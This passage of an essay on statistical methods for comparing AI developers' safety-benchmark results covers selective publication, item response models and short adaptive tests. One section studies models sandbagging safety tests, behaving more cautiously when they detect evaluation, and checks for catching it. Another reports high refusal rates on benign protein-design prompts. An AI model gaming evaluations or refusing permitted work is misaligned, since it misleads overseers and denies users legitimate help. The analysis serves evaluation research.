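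A larger set of simulations varied the share of blanks and the spread of difficulties over 150 combinations. The averages had their lowest correlation with the true values, 0.24, when 70% of the table was blank, the difficulties spanned five units, and weaker systems tended to get easier items. When the blanks fell at random, the lowest correlation was 0.77. The two-parameter model's correlation never fell below 0.993.

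These results are much stronger evidence against averaging than for the two-parameter model. Kang generated the data from the same family of models later fitted to them, and acknowledges that this favors the method. The simulated data also had properties that published safety scores are not guaranteed to have. No simulated developer had trained on a particular item, and no product was good at stopping one attack but bad at another of equal difficulty. The simulations guaranteed overlap, with at least three systems on every item in the four worked examples, and each result was based on 100 or more attempts.

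The reason a score is missing matters even more. In Kang's simulations, the chance of a missing score depended on the item's difficulty and the system's place in the ranking, but not on how well the system happened to do on that item. The model can adjust for an item's difficulty because other systems' results on it show how hard it is. It has no similar way to adjust when a developer withholds a result because they dislike it.

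### Keeping the best of many tries

The best-documented case of withheld results comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that measures popularity rather than safety. A user writes a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the log-odds that one model beats another equal to the difference between their strengths. Bradley–Terry has the same form as the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of an item.

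In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased variants at once, without requiring them to publish every score. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use.

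Suppose a developer tests 27 variants on 100 prompts each, and every variant has a true pass rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the highest score will on average be about 10 points too high. With 1,000 prompts each, the excess falls to about 3 points. If the variants' true pass rates differ, picking the highest scorer also tends to select a better variant. For example, if the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and each variant is tested on 100 prompts, the highest scorer is on average about 7 points better than a typical variant, and its score is another 7 points too high. Retesting it on fresh prompts would remove the upward bias in its score while keeping the real improvement.

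Private testing also gives a company more of the leaderboard's prompts, as does having its released models shown more often on the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same prompts are therefore easier for a developer that has more of this data.

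The site also retired models unevenly. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that it had dropped without notice, compared with 47 on its official list of retirements. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. They argue that these removals can violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and make the rankings unreliable. Losing one model does little harm when many others connect the same rivals, but in a sparse network of contests, the retired model may have been one of the few links between two groups. New votes can no longer strengthen that link, and the old votes reflect the prompts that users were writing at the time.

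Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say its experience there prompted the study. They grant that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting users try anonymous models that are still in development. They object to companies being able to withdraw the scores, and they want the site to publish every result, including those of private variants. They suggest a limit of perhaps three variants per company at a time.

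### Modeling the decision to publish

Economists have a standard method for data that are missing because of what they would have shown. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and the loan officer may have turned down applicants for reasons that never reached the file. James Heckman's selection model, from 1979, deals with this by modeling the decision and the outcome together. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, applies it to machine learning and, briefly, to benchmark scores. For published safety scores, it would work like this:

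1. Write an equation for publishing. A developer publishes a score if w + u is greater than zero. Here w is the part of the decision that observable facts predict, such as the benchmark's popularity, and u is everything else. The model assumes that u follows a standard bell curve.

2. Write an equation for the score. The score is f + ε, where f is what the model's and benchmark's observable features predict and ε is the remainder, with standard deviation σ. An analyst sees the score only if the developer published it.

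3. Let u and ε be correlated, and call the correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, developers tend to publish scores that are better than their features would predict. If ρ is zero, the blanks are harmless once the analysis takes the observable features into account.

4. Work out the average published score. It equals f + ρσλ, where λ (the inverse Mills ratio) is the height of the bell curve at w divided by the chance of publishing. When developers publish 90% of their scores, λ is about 0.2. At 50% it is 0.8, and at 10% it is nearly 1.8.

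5. Estimate the chance of publishing from the pattern of filled and empty cells, and calculate λ for each published score. Then regress the published scores on their features and λ together. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and subtracting ρσλ from the average published score leaves f.

In the extreme case where ρ is 1 and σ is one log-odds unit, a developer that publishes half its scores will look 0.8 units safer than it is. A true pass rate of 50% would look like 69%.

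The fifth step works well only if some variable affects whether a result is published without affecting the score. Economists call this an instrument. Suppose two groups of benchmarks are equally hard, but a rule unrelated to scores makes developers publish 90% of their results on the first group and only 50% on the second. If published scores average 0.3 units higher on the second group, the difference must come from selection. λ differs by 0.6 between the groups, so ρσ is about 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the published averages are too high by about 0.1 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

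Without an instrument, the same features predict both publication and the score. If published scores are higher on obscure benchmarks, those benchmarks may be easier, or developers may publish results on them only when their models do well. Only the exact shape of λ can separate these explanations, and that shape depends on the assumption that u and ε are normally distributed. λ is nearly straight over much of its range, so the effect of selective publication would look almost the same as an ordinary linear effect of obscurity on the score.

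Howe tested the two-step method described above on simulated data with a true correlation of 0.9, in the region where selection had hidden most of the outcomes. The method had almost no bias when it had an instrument, and its 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time. Without an instrument, the bias was about one and a half times the standard deviation of the noise, and coverage fell to 40.3%. A version that estimated both equations at once had 84.7% coverage without an instrument, but only because its intervals were very wide, and its central estimates were still badly wrong.

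Another common remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that are rarely published. Howe gave this method the exact selection probabilities, which nobody would have in practice, and its intervals still contained the true value only 43.1% of the time. Weighting makes the published cases resemble the full set in their observable features, but it can't correct for published cases having better results than unpublished cases with the same features.

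Howe then tried the Heckman model on results from Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark scores from research papers. For each type of task, the data covered the eight datasets that papers reported most often. The score and publishing equations both used the dataset and the method's results on other datasets, so there was no instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached 1 or −1. The data probably contained too little information about the correlation to keep the estimate away from these limits. A true correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the hidden part of the score completely determines the hidden part of the publishing decision, which is much less likely.

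Some other fits gave less extreme correlations, but some were positive and others negative. For papers that reported results on the image-recognition test ImageNet, the estimated correlation for also reporting a variant called ImageNet-ReaL was 0.87. For machine translation it was −0.90, which would suggest that researchers preferred to publish disappointing results. Howe presents these results as a warning rather than as an estimate of publication bias. They also come from capability scores in research papers, so they don't show how AI companies select their safety results.

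Howe suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Neither looks promising for safety tests. Companies' own reports have no page limits, and an older benchmark is more likely to be in a model's training data, so its release date may affect the score directly. A more basic problem is that the publishing equation requires a list of the scores that developers could have published, including the ones they withheld. A public leaderboard has no row for a private variant that a company discarded, and a blank cell may mean either that the developer withheld the score or that it never ran the test.

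If we knew how many tests a developer ran, we could make a cruder but safer calculation. Suppose a company ran ten tests of equal size and published six, with an average pass rate of 90%. Its average over all ten must lie between 54% and 94%, depending on the four unpublished results. The range is wide, but calculating it requires no instrument and no assumption about motives. If the company doesn't disclose how many tests it ran, the average has no useful lower limit. Singh and colleagues propose a rule against withdrawing scores, which would reveal both the number of tests and the missing results.

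### Releasing results item by item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should by default publish the full record of an evaluation rather than only averages, including each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. One of its examples involves the knowledge test MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a successor designed to be harder. A group of 72 newer models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than 66 older models had scored on MMLU. The newer models may know more, or they may have seen the questions in training, and readers can't tell which from the averages.

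To show that such releases are practical, the paper presents OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record stores the original item separately from the exact input the model received, along with the model's settings. With these records, an analyst could check which items two developers have in common and fit an item response model to those items. A second judge could also regrade the stored responses without rerunning the models. OpenAI's staff found the grader errors that favored o3 over Claude by reading individual responses, which outsiders can't do when only an average is published.

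Item-level data wouldn't end selective reporting. A developer could release every response from the three tests it did well on and never mention the other seven. The releases would need to include a list of all the tests the developer ran, preferably one it had committed to in advance. Old items also don't link different developers' results unless somebody runs both developers' models on them.

The main drawback of publishing test items is that developers can train on them more easily. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a theoretical game in which an evaluator draws tasks at random from a private pool and a developer gradually learns what to expect. Their upper limit on the resulting loss to society rises with the number of tasks revealed relative to the size of the pool. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* treats such contamination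 as manageable and asks for release only where it is legal and ethical. Publishing safety test prompts may also be dangerous.

Developers could avoid much of this conflict by publishing a code for each item and a record of which models passed it, while keeping the prompts private. An item response model needs no other data to estimate difficulty and tendency. If developers used the same codes for the same items, outsiders could separate difficulty from tendency on the shared items, but they would have to trust each developer's grading.

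## Latent-variable models fitted to full response tables

Many problems with published scores disappear if one evaluator runs every model on every item. The response table then has few blanks, no developer has chosen which results to show, and any two models can be compared on every item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built their table by sending each prompt to each model through OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models. Spagliardi and colleagues ran two of their six benchmarks the same way and took results for the other four from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard.

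To judge how hard an item is, an analyst needs to know how safe the models that failed it usually are, but judging their safety requires knowing what the items are like. Item response models avoid this circularity by estimating the models' safety and the items' characteristics together.

### Equal scores, different tendencies

Under the Rasch model, two models with equal scores on the same items always get the same tendency. The two-parameter model, which also gives each item a discrimination, can rank one above the other. Suppose two models each pass two of four items, all with a difficulty of 0:

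| | Discrimination | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | pass | fail |
| Item 2 | 2 | pass | fail |
| Item 3 | 0.5 | fail | pass |
| Item 4 | 0.5 | fail | pass |
| Raw score | | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted total | | 4 | 1 |
| Estimated tendency | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The weighted total is the sum of the discriminations of the items a model passed. If the analyst assumes beforehand that tendencies follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable tendency θ satisfies:

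θ = weighted total − the average weighted total of models with tendency θ

Models with a tendency of 0.5 would average about 3.5 on these items. A's total is 4, which is 0.5 higher, so A's estimate is 0.5. With only four items, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.6, so this is weak evidence that A is the safer model.

Difficulty does not affect the weighted total. If all the discriminations were equal, a model that passed only the two hardest items would get the same estimate as one that passed only the two easiest. Difficulty does affect the estimate when models take different items, because harder items lower the average total that the formula subtracts.

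*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, warns that this defines ability differently from accuracy, and that readers who aren't told so can easily misinterpret the results. Safety testing requires extra care because discrimination measures how well an item separates models that do well on the rest of the test from models that do badly, not how much harm a failure would cause. If item 3 were a request for help making a nerve agent, A's failure on it might matter more than both of B's failures.

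### Marginal maximum likelihood

The example took the discriminations and difficulties as known. In practice the analyst has to estimate them, and treating every model's tendency as one more unknown can bias the results. Marginal maximum likelihood, the method Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, instead averages over the tendencies each model might have while it fits the items. The classic algorithm, which Bock and Aitkin published in 1981, works like this:

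1. Guess a difficulty and a discrimination for every item. Lay out a grid of possible tendencies, say from −4 to 4, and weight each grid point by the height of the bell curve there.

2. For each model, work out how probable its whole row of passes and failures would be at each grid point. Multiply by the weights and rescale so that the results sum to 1. With only three grid points, −1, 0 and 1, model A in the table would get probabilities of 3%, 47% and 50%.

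3. For each item, add up these probabilities over all the models, and then over just the models that passed. This gives an estimated number of models at each grid point and an estimated number of passes there.

4. Refit each item's difficulty and discrimination to those numbers.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the item parameters stop changing.

6. Hold the item parameters fixed and find each model's most probable tendency, as in the example.

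The bell curve also sets the scale, so a tendency of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the population the models supposedly come from.

### Variational fitting

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the same two-parameter model by variational inference, which copes better with very large tables:

1. Give every unknown a prior. They used a bell curve for each difficulty and a log-normal curve, which allows only positive values, for each discrimination.

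2. Give every unknown a second curve of some simple shape, with an adjustable center and width. This curve approximates what the analyst should believe about the unknown after seeing the data.

3. Draw values from these curves and check how well they predict the response table. Subtract a penalty for how far the curves have moved from the priors.

4. Adjust the centers and widths a little in the direction that improves the result.

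5. Repeat. Spagliardi and colleagues made 1,000 passes and then calculated each model's tendency with the formula above.

The simple curves usually treat the unknowns as independent, but errors in tendencies and difficulties are often correlated, so the method can make the estimates look more certain than they are. The estimates may also be less accurate. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a rival method, compared several fitting methods and found that py-irt, the software Spagliardi and colleagues used, was substantially less accurate than the rest. Spagliardi and colleagues found that their fitted models closely reproduced each item's share of safe responses, with a typical error of at most 4 percentage points. But they checked this on the data used for fitting, so, as they acknowledge, it is not an out-of-sample test.

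### Three kinds of safety, or three kinds of judge

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted each of their eight benchmarks separately, which gave every model eight tendencies. They then took the 134 models with valid scores on every item and looked for a few underlying factors that could explain how the eight tendencies correlate. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

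- Refusal strictness combines HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all reward refusing harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard in reverse. Models with high tendencies on HarmBench usually have high ones on SORRY-Bench too (a correlation of 0.89) and low ones on OR-Bench-Hard, where refusing counts as a failure.
- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer and has almost no correlation with refusal strictness.
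- Contextual harm combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a set of health-related prompts. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

The evidence for more than one factor is strong, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between two and three. When they fitted all the items at once instead of one benchmark at a time, the two-factor model scored best on a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

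Oddly, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer consist of harmful requests, like HarmBench, but neither is in the same factor as HarmBench. The judges may be part of the reason. The two benchmarks in the contextual harm factor are the only two that use string matching. All four in the refusal factor use language models as judges, and the two in the truthfulness factor use a trained classifier and a trained similarity measure. The factors could therefore reflect differences between judges as well as between kinds of safety. Regrading all the stored responses with one judge would help distinguish these explanations.

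An average over several safety benchmarks can be misleading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and tried to reproduce the ranking from 25 well-chosen items. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that strictness raised the score on all three benchmarks. Models that do well on AHB tend to do badly on TruthfulQA (a correlation of −0.56), so which developer looks safest may depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the evaluator included.

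### Short tests

Once the items have difficulties and discriminations, an evaluator can pick the most useful ones. In the two-parameter model, the information an item provides about a model is:

discrimination² × chance of passing × chance of failing

If a model has an even chance of passing an item, the item provides 16 times as much information with a discrimination of 2 as with a discrimination of 0.5. An adaptive test gives the model the most informative item, updates the model's estimated tendency, and then chooses the next item. Models therefore take different items, but the items' estimated difficulties put the results on one scale.

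Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on three quarters of their models and tested the method on the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank on longer tests, and at 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

Spagliardi and colleagues measured how well short tests reproduced the full ranking of ten held-out models. On AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 categories of risk, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, adaptive selection gave a correlation of 0.82 after 3,000 items, while random selection passed 0.90 after about 556. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptive ones. That seems to conflict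 with the other study, but that study used a different pool of models and measured error in the score rather than agreement in rank.

A short test predicts the result of the long one, so it also reproduces the long test's flaws. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that the selected items may not stay informative for future models. This matters when comparing developers, because a new training method may change which items distinguish one developer's models from the others.

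### Catching a model that behaves differently under test

A model's estimated tendency is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. A model can sandbag a capability test by deliberately giving worse answers than it could. On a safety test, the greater worry is that a model detects the test and acts more cautiously than usual, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also call sandbagging. They simulated this by telling models in the system prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some runs applied the instruction to every item (uniform sandbagging), while others applied it only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

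One check, called person-fit, flags AI models whose pattern of responses is improbable under the fitted latent-variable model. For example, an AI model that fails easy items and passes hard ones may be flagged even if its total score is ordinary. On 196 HarmBench items, with the threshold set to flag 10% of normal models, the check flagged 90% of the runs targeted at one category and 97% of the runs with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of the uniform runs, in which the model is more cautious on every item, because such a model looks much like one with a higher latent tendency.

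To catch uniform sandbagging, the evaluator can compare the model's tendency with an earlier estimate. Uniform sandbagging raised the tendency by a median of 1.69 log-odds units, and a 40-item test flagged 84% of the uniform runs. The two checks together caught 94–97% of each type of sandbagging. There were only about 30 runs of each type, though, and two checks will presumably raise more false alarms than one. A newly released model may have no trustworthy earlier estimate, and a model trained to hide its behavior could be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

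The model behind an API can also change without its name changing. To detect this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared an endpoint's responses to individual items with stored responses from the original model. They collected responses to 500 items from 16 API endpoints and correctly matched 13 of 14 distinct models. Two catalog entries agreed so closely that they probably served the same weights. Another endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of items, when resampling alone would be expected to change 2.0%. An evaluator who combines results from different dates could mistake such a change for a difference between developers or a change in the items' difficulty.

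### Models near the ceiling

Safety scores often cluster near 100%. Spagliardi and colleagues examined results on 1,000 conversations from Anthropic's red-team dataset, in which people tried to provoke harmful responses. Of 77 models, 67 scored above 95%, but the estimated latent tendencies of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% can therefore be almost five units apart.

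Much of that separation comes from the log-odds scale, which doesn't require an item response model. On 1,000 items, a score of 95.7% means 43 failures and a score of 99.9% means one. The log-odds computed directly from these scores are 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8. Ranking the models by tendency instead of raw score also hardly changes their order. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks.

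The gap between 43 failures and one is too large to be luck, but small differences in tendency among the very safest models mean little. A single mistake by the judge could turn one failure in 1,000 into two, which changes the log-odds by 0.7. The log-odds scale makes differences near the ceiling easier to see without making them more certain. Evaluators would need harder items to measure those differences well.

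The estimates also fit poorly with the bell curve the method assumes. If tendencies followed that curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, about 12% of models would be above 1.19 and roughly one in a billion would be above 6. In this pool, 87% of the models were at 1.19 or higher. The pool contains a large cluster of very cautious models and a few much less cautious ones, so calling one model "five standard units" safer than another can be misleading.

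### Few models, many items

Psychologists developed item response theory for tests with thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions, but AI evaluations often have fewer than 200 models and thousands of items. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulates response tables from known true values, based on six widely used benchmarks. It tests four fitting methods, including marginal maximum likelihood and variational inference, in 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' tendencies did not follow a bell curve. Small, clustered pools of models are common in safety testing, as the red-team results illustrate.

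Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own data. They split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half. Without priors on the item parameters, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so most of their apparent advantage was due to chance. With priors, the figures rose to 68% and 76%, which means the estimates for the selected items were still noticeably too high.

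*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports much more stable difficulty estimates from far fewer models. Sun, Yu and colleagues used 12 models to estimate item difficulties on 21 benchmarks of math, coding, science and other skills, then repeated the fit 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The new difficulties had an average correlation of 0.993 with the originals, and the lowest correlation in any refit was 0.914.

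These results conflict less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues used the Rasch model, which has no item discriminations to estimate. They chose models of widely varying ability, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and ran each item up to 32 times per model. Safety evaluators often have only one response per item, from models that mostly pass. Jiang and colleagues compared estimates with known true values, whereas leaving out one model shows only whether the estimates depend heavily on that model.

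The leave-one-out test is also easy to pass, because each refit keeps 11 of the original 12 models. If difficulty were just an average over the models, and the models' results on an item were unrelated, difficulties estimated with and without one model would still have a correlation of √(11/12), or about 0.96. By the same rough calculation, a correlation of 0.993 after dropping one model implies a correlation of only about 0.8 between difficulties estimated from two separate sets of 12 similar models. That is still respectable, but many items could change rank from one set to the other.

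The two studies also differ on whether to estimate discriminations. Sun and colleagues compared models using BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, and the Rasch model scored better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks for which they estimated difficulties. On the other four, the two-parameter fits had computational problems. The Rasch model also had the better BIC on seven of Fonseca Rivera's eight safety benchmarks, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept the two-parameter model because other tests favored it and the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. In the small table above, A leads B by one unit under one model and ties with it under the other. A safety ranking that depends on the choice of model deserves little confidence, so evaluators could reasonably fit both and report where the results differ.

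### Difficulty depends on the pool

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulties and discriminations are specific to the models in the study and are not fixed properties of the items. This is partly because the zero point is arbitrary. If the models' average tendency defines zero, adding safer models makes every item look easier without changing the differences between items.

The order of item difficulty can also change if developers have different strengths. Suppose A's models pass a chemistry item 88% of the time and a privacy item 50% of the time, while B's models do the reverse. Both developers have the same average pass rate across the two items. If 80% of the models in the pool are A's, the overall pass rates are 80% for chemistry and 58% for privacy, so the privacy item looks about 1.1 log-odds units harder. If 80% are B's, it looks about 1.1 units easier.

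A third developer whose model took only the privacy item would then get a tendency 1.1 units higher in the first pool than in the second, even with the same responses. Adding more models in the same proportions would not help, because the additive model cannot represent A's and B's different strengths and so treats the majority's pattern as the items' difficulty.

The pool of 192 models in the Fonseca Rivera study was uneven, with 36 from Alibaba and six from Anthropic, and three of the Anthropic models lacked results on at least one benchmark. If Alibaba's models share an unusual weakness on some item, that item will look hard for all models. The pool also contains fewer than 192 independent models, because it includes several versions of the same model and several models that one company built on another's weights.

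The pool of models also affects the factor structure found in safety results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that correlations between tests appear when the range of item difficulties creates enough variation in the population. If every model in a pool refused nearly all harmful requests, scores on the refusal benchmarks would vary little, and the refusal factor might disappear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also had to remove items that every model passed or every model failed, although those items might still separate later models.

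### A model's tendency is not a developer effect

A latent-variable model fitted to a full response table estimates a tendency for each AI model, but its equation has no separate term for the developer. The estimate therefore combines the effects of the developer's safety training with those of the AI model's size, age, capability and access route.

WMDP-Bio, one of the benchmarks Spagliardi and colleagues used, consists of multiple-choice biology questions related to bioweapons, and a correct answer counts as unsafe. A model can therefore look safe only because it doesn't know the answers. A model that guessed at random among four options would score about 75% for safety.

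Averaging the tendencies of each developer's models does not solve this, because the average depends on which of that developer's models are in the table. For some models, it also isn't clear whose choices the average would describe. For example, the Fonseca Rivera pool includes a model that DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama, so the model's behavior reflects decisions by both companies.

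A developer's influence may also change a model's results on individual items without changing its overall tendency. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 8,911 pairs of models. In 41 of those pairs, a 40-item test could not separate the two models on any benchmark, and 17 of the 41 paired models from different developers. Yet the two models in these 41 pairs gave different results on a median of 1,052 items. Some of that disagreement is noise, but the rest may include effects of each developer's training, which largely cancel out when the analyst reduces a model to a few numbers.

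## Comparing developers on the same prompts

Giving every model the same prompts removes differences in test difficulty, but the analyst still has to get from models to developers. Splitting each model's tendency into a developer effect and the model's own deviation turns the Rasch model into:

log-odds that model m passes item i = δ_d + u_m − β_i

Here δ_d is the effect of developer d, and u_m is the deviation of model m, which captures how the model differs from the developer's other models, for example in size, age or safety training. To separate the two, the analyst either constrains each developer's deviations to average zero or assumes that they come from a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance of that distribution, σ², measures how much models from the same developer differ.

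### More prompts or more models

Suppose developers A and B have M_A and M_B models, and each model attempts n items once. The uncertainty about the gap between the two developer effects is roughly:

variance of the estimated gap = (σ² + s²/n) × (1/M_A + 1/M_B)

Here s² is the noise in a single response, which is about 4 on the log-odds scale when pass rates are near 50%. More items shrink s²/n toward zero but leave σ² as it was. With σ² = 1, four models per developer and 100 items, the gap has a standard error of about 0.72. Using 10,000 items would reduce it only to 0.71, while keeping the 100 items and testing eight models per developer would reduce it to 0.51. An evaluator who adds items learns more about the four models already in the test, but nothing about how a fifth would have turned out. (A company choosing between two particular models can ignore all this, because it doesn't need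 a developer effect.)

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran into this limit with real benchmarks. It compared how models ranked on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, with how they ranked at recognizing harmless records of agents' work on another benchmark, R-Judge. Among the first seven models, those that did well on one tended to do badly on the other (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A shortage of test items can't explain the change, because redrawing the items at random hardly altered either ranking. The choice of models mattered much more, and a quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

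Many developers have only one model in a study. A random-effects analysis can still estimate an effect for each of them by estimating σ² from developers with several models and assuming it is the same for all developers. Suppose σ² and the variance of the developer effects are both 1, and a developer's only model has a tendency 2 units above average. The estimated developer effect is then 1, because the analysis attributes half of the deviation to the developer and half to the model. If the developer had four models with a mean tendency 2 units above average, the estimate would be 1.6.

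### The Anthropic effect in RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues arranged RefusalBench's 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. Each triple contains the same kind of protein-design task for three different targets. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds to the target, and the targets are a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Fixed rules based on public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms put the three versions in the benign, borderline and dual-use tiers.

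The triples hold the type of task constant across tiers, so a higher refusal rate for the toxin can't be due to a switch from, say, writing code to designing enzymes. The wording still varies somewhat. In that example, the benign and dual-use versions name different software and ask for different binding strengths. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference in prompt length between the tiers, and no technical keywords that appeared in only one tier. Developers can be compared because all 19 models received the same 141 prompts and the same short system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), not because of the triples.

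Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. To estimate the developer effect, Weidener and colleagues fitted this equation to 12,684 responses from 18 of the models:

log-odds of a refusal = baseline + Anthropic effect + task type + risk tier

The Anthropic effect was 3.05 units, which is the 21-fold difference in odds (21.03 before rounding). On the log-odds scale, its two intervals differ greatly in width:

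| Treats as related | 95% interval for the odds ratio | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the same prompt | 14.58 to 30.34 | 0.73 |
| Responses from the same model | 5.70 to 77.55 | 2.61 |

The first interval describes how much the estimate might change with different prompts but the same 18 models. The second describes how much it might change with different models, which is what matters for a claim about a developer. The second interval is about 3.6 times as wide on the log scale. Since precision improves with the square root of the number of models, narrowing it to the width of the first would take about 13 times as many models, or roughly 50 from Anthropic and 180 from other developers.

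Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the method used to compute it works best with many models on each side, and the comparison includes only four from Anthropic. Three of those were nearly interchangeable, with overall refusal rates of 75.0%, 75.0% and 74.6%.

Weidener and colleagues defended clustering by prompt because only 2.2% of "total outcome variance" came from the identity of the prompt. That total includes the large differences between models, so the figure doesn't mean that the prompts were nearly interchangeable. Weidener and colleagues put the variance between prompts at 0.405 on the log-odds scale. The usual formula compares this with the chance variation in a logistic model, which has a variance of 3.29. Leaving out the differences between models, prompts would then account for about 11% of the total. A later analysis with a separate term for each model and each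 prompt gave a variance of 0.85 between prompts and 2.70 between models. The larger variance between models is the better reason to cluster by model.

The equation for the 21-fold effect has no such term for individual models, so it compares pooled refusal rates and doesn't estimate the δ's defined above. Averaging each model's own log-odds, without adjusting for task or tier, gives a gap of about 4.4, or an odds ratio of about 80. This average gives great weight to models that almost never refuse, because a drop from 1% to 0.1% is as large on the log-odds scale as a drop from 50% to 9%. Rates that low are also sensitive to the definition of a refusal, which varies within the paper. In the methods section, refusals include empty or off-topic responses, but in the results section they include evasive responses instead. On the dual-use prompts, DeepSeek R1 refused 4.7% of the time by the first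 definition and never by the second.

The data show that Anthropic's models refused far more than the mix of 14 other models, but they give little idea of how unusual Anthropic is among developers. The other models came from 11 developers, eight of which had only one model each. One of those eight models, Kimi K2.6, refused more often than any other model, including Anthropic's.

A single odds ratio also hides a large interaction with risk:

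| Tier | Anthropic refusals | Other developers' refusals | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 43.8% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% | 68 |
| Dual-use | 100% | 25.2% | infinite |

These odds ratios come directly from the refusal rates, without adjusting for type of task. The 21-fold figure is a kind of average of them, and it depends on RefusalBench having equal numbers of prompts in each tier. When Weidener and colleagues left out the dual-use tier, where Anthropic's perfect record has no finite log-odds, the adjusted odds ratio fell to 12.9.

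Developers can differ in refusal rates without differing in safety. Subtracting a model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts removes any general reluctance that raises both rates equally. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 79 percentage points, although six models refused more often overall. The three older Claude models had differences of about 67 points each, Claude Opus 4.7 had 23 and Kimi K2.6 had 4.

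The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose, so it is debatable whether a model should refuse them. All five authors work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and write from the point of view of researchers whose automated protein-design work stops when a model refuses. That may influence which refusals they regard as errors, but they published the 141 prompts and the classified responses, so others can check the rates.

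### Evidence for the access route

Weidener and colleagues attribute the effect to Anthropic's access route partly because nearly all the refusals cited safety policy. They also tested five of the models on 36 of the prompts under four other system-prompt conditions, one of which told the model to refuse whenever it was in doubt. With that instruction, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 86.7% of the time, though it never refused in the other three conditions, and Mistral Large 3's refusal rate rose from 0% to 35.6%. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94.4% and 100% throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's between 80.6% and 87.2%.

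Opus 4.7's refusal rate had little room to rise, so its stability is weak evidence. Sonnet 4.6 is more informative. It refused 41.7% of the benign prompts both with the original system prompt and when told to refuse if in doubt. A filter outside the model that checks mainly the user's request would produce this result, and most of the Anthropic refusals in this test were notices that the content had been filtered.

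Sonnet's refusal rate on benign prompts rose to 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. If a filter was responsible for the refusals, the system prompt had some effect on it.

### Matching models to compare single items

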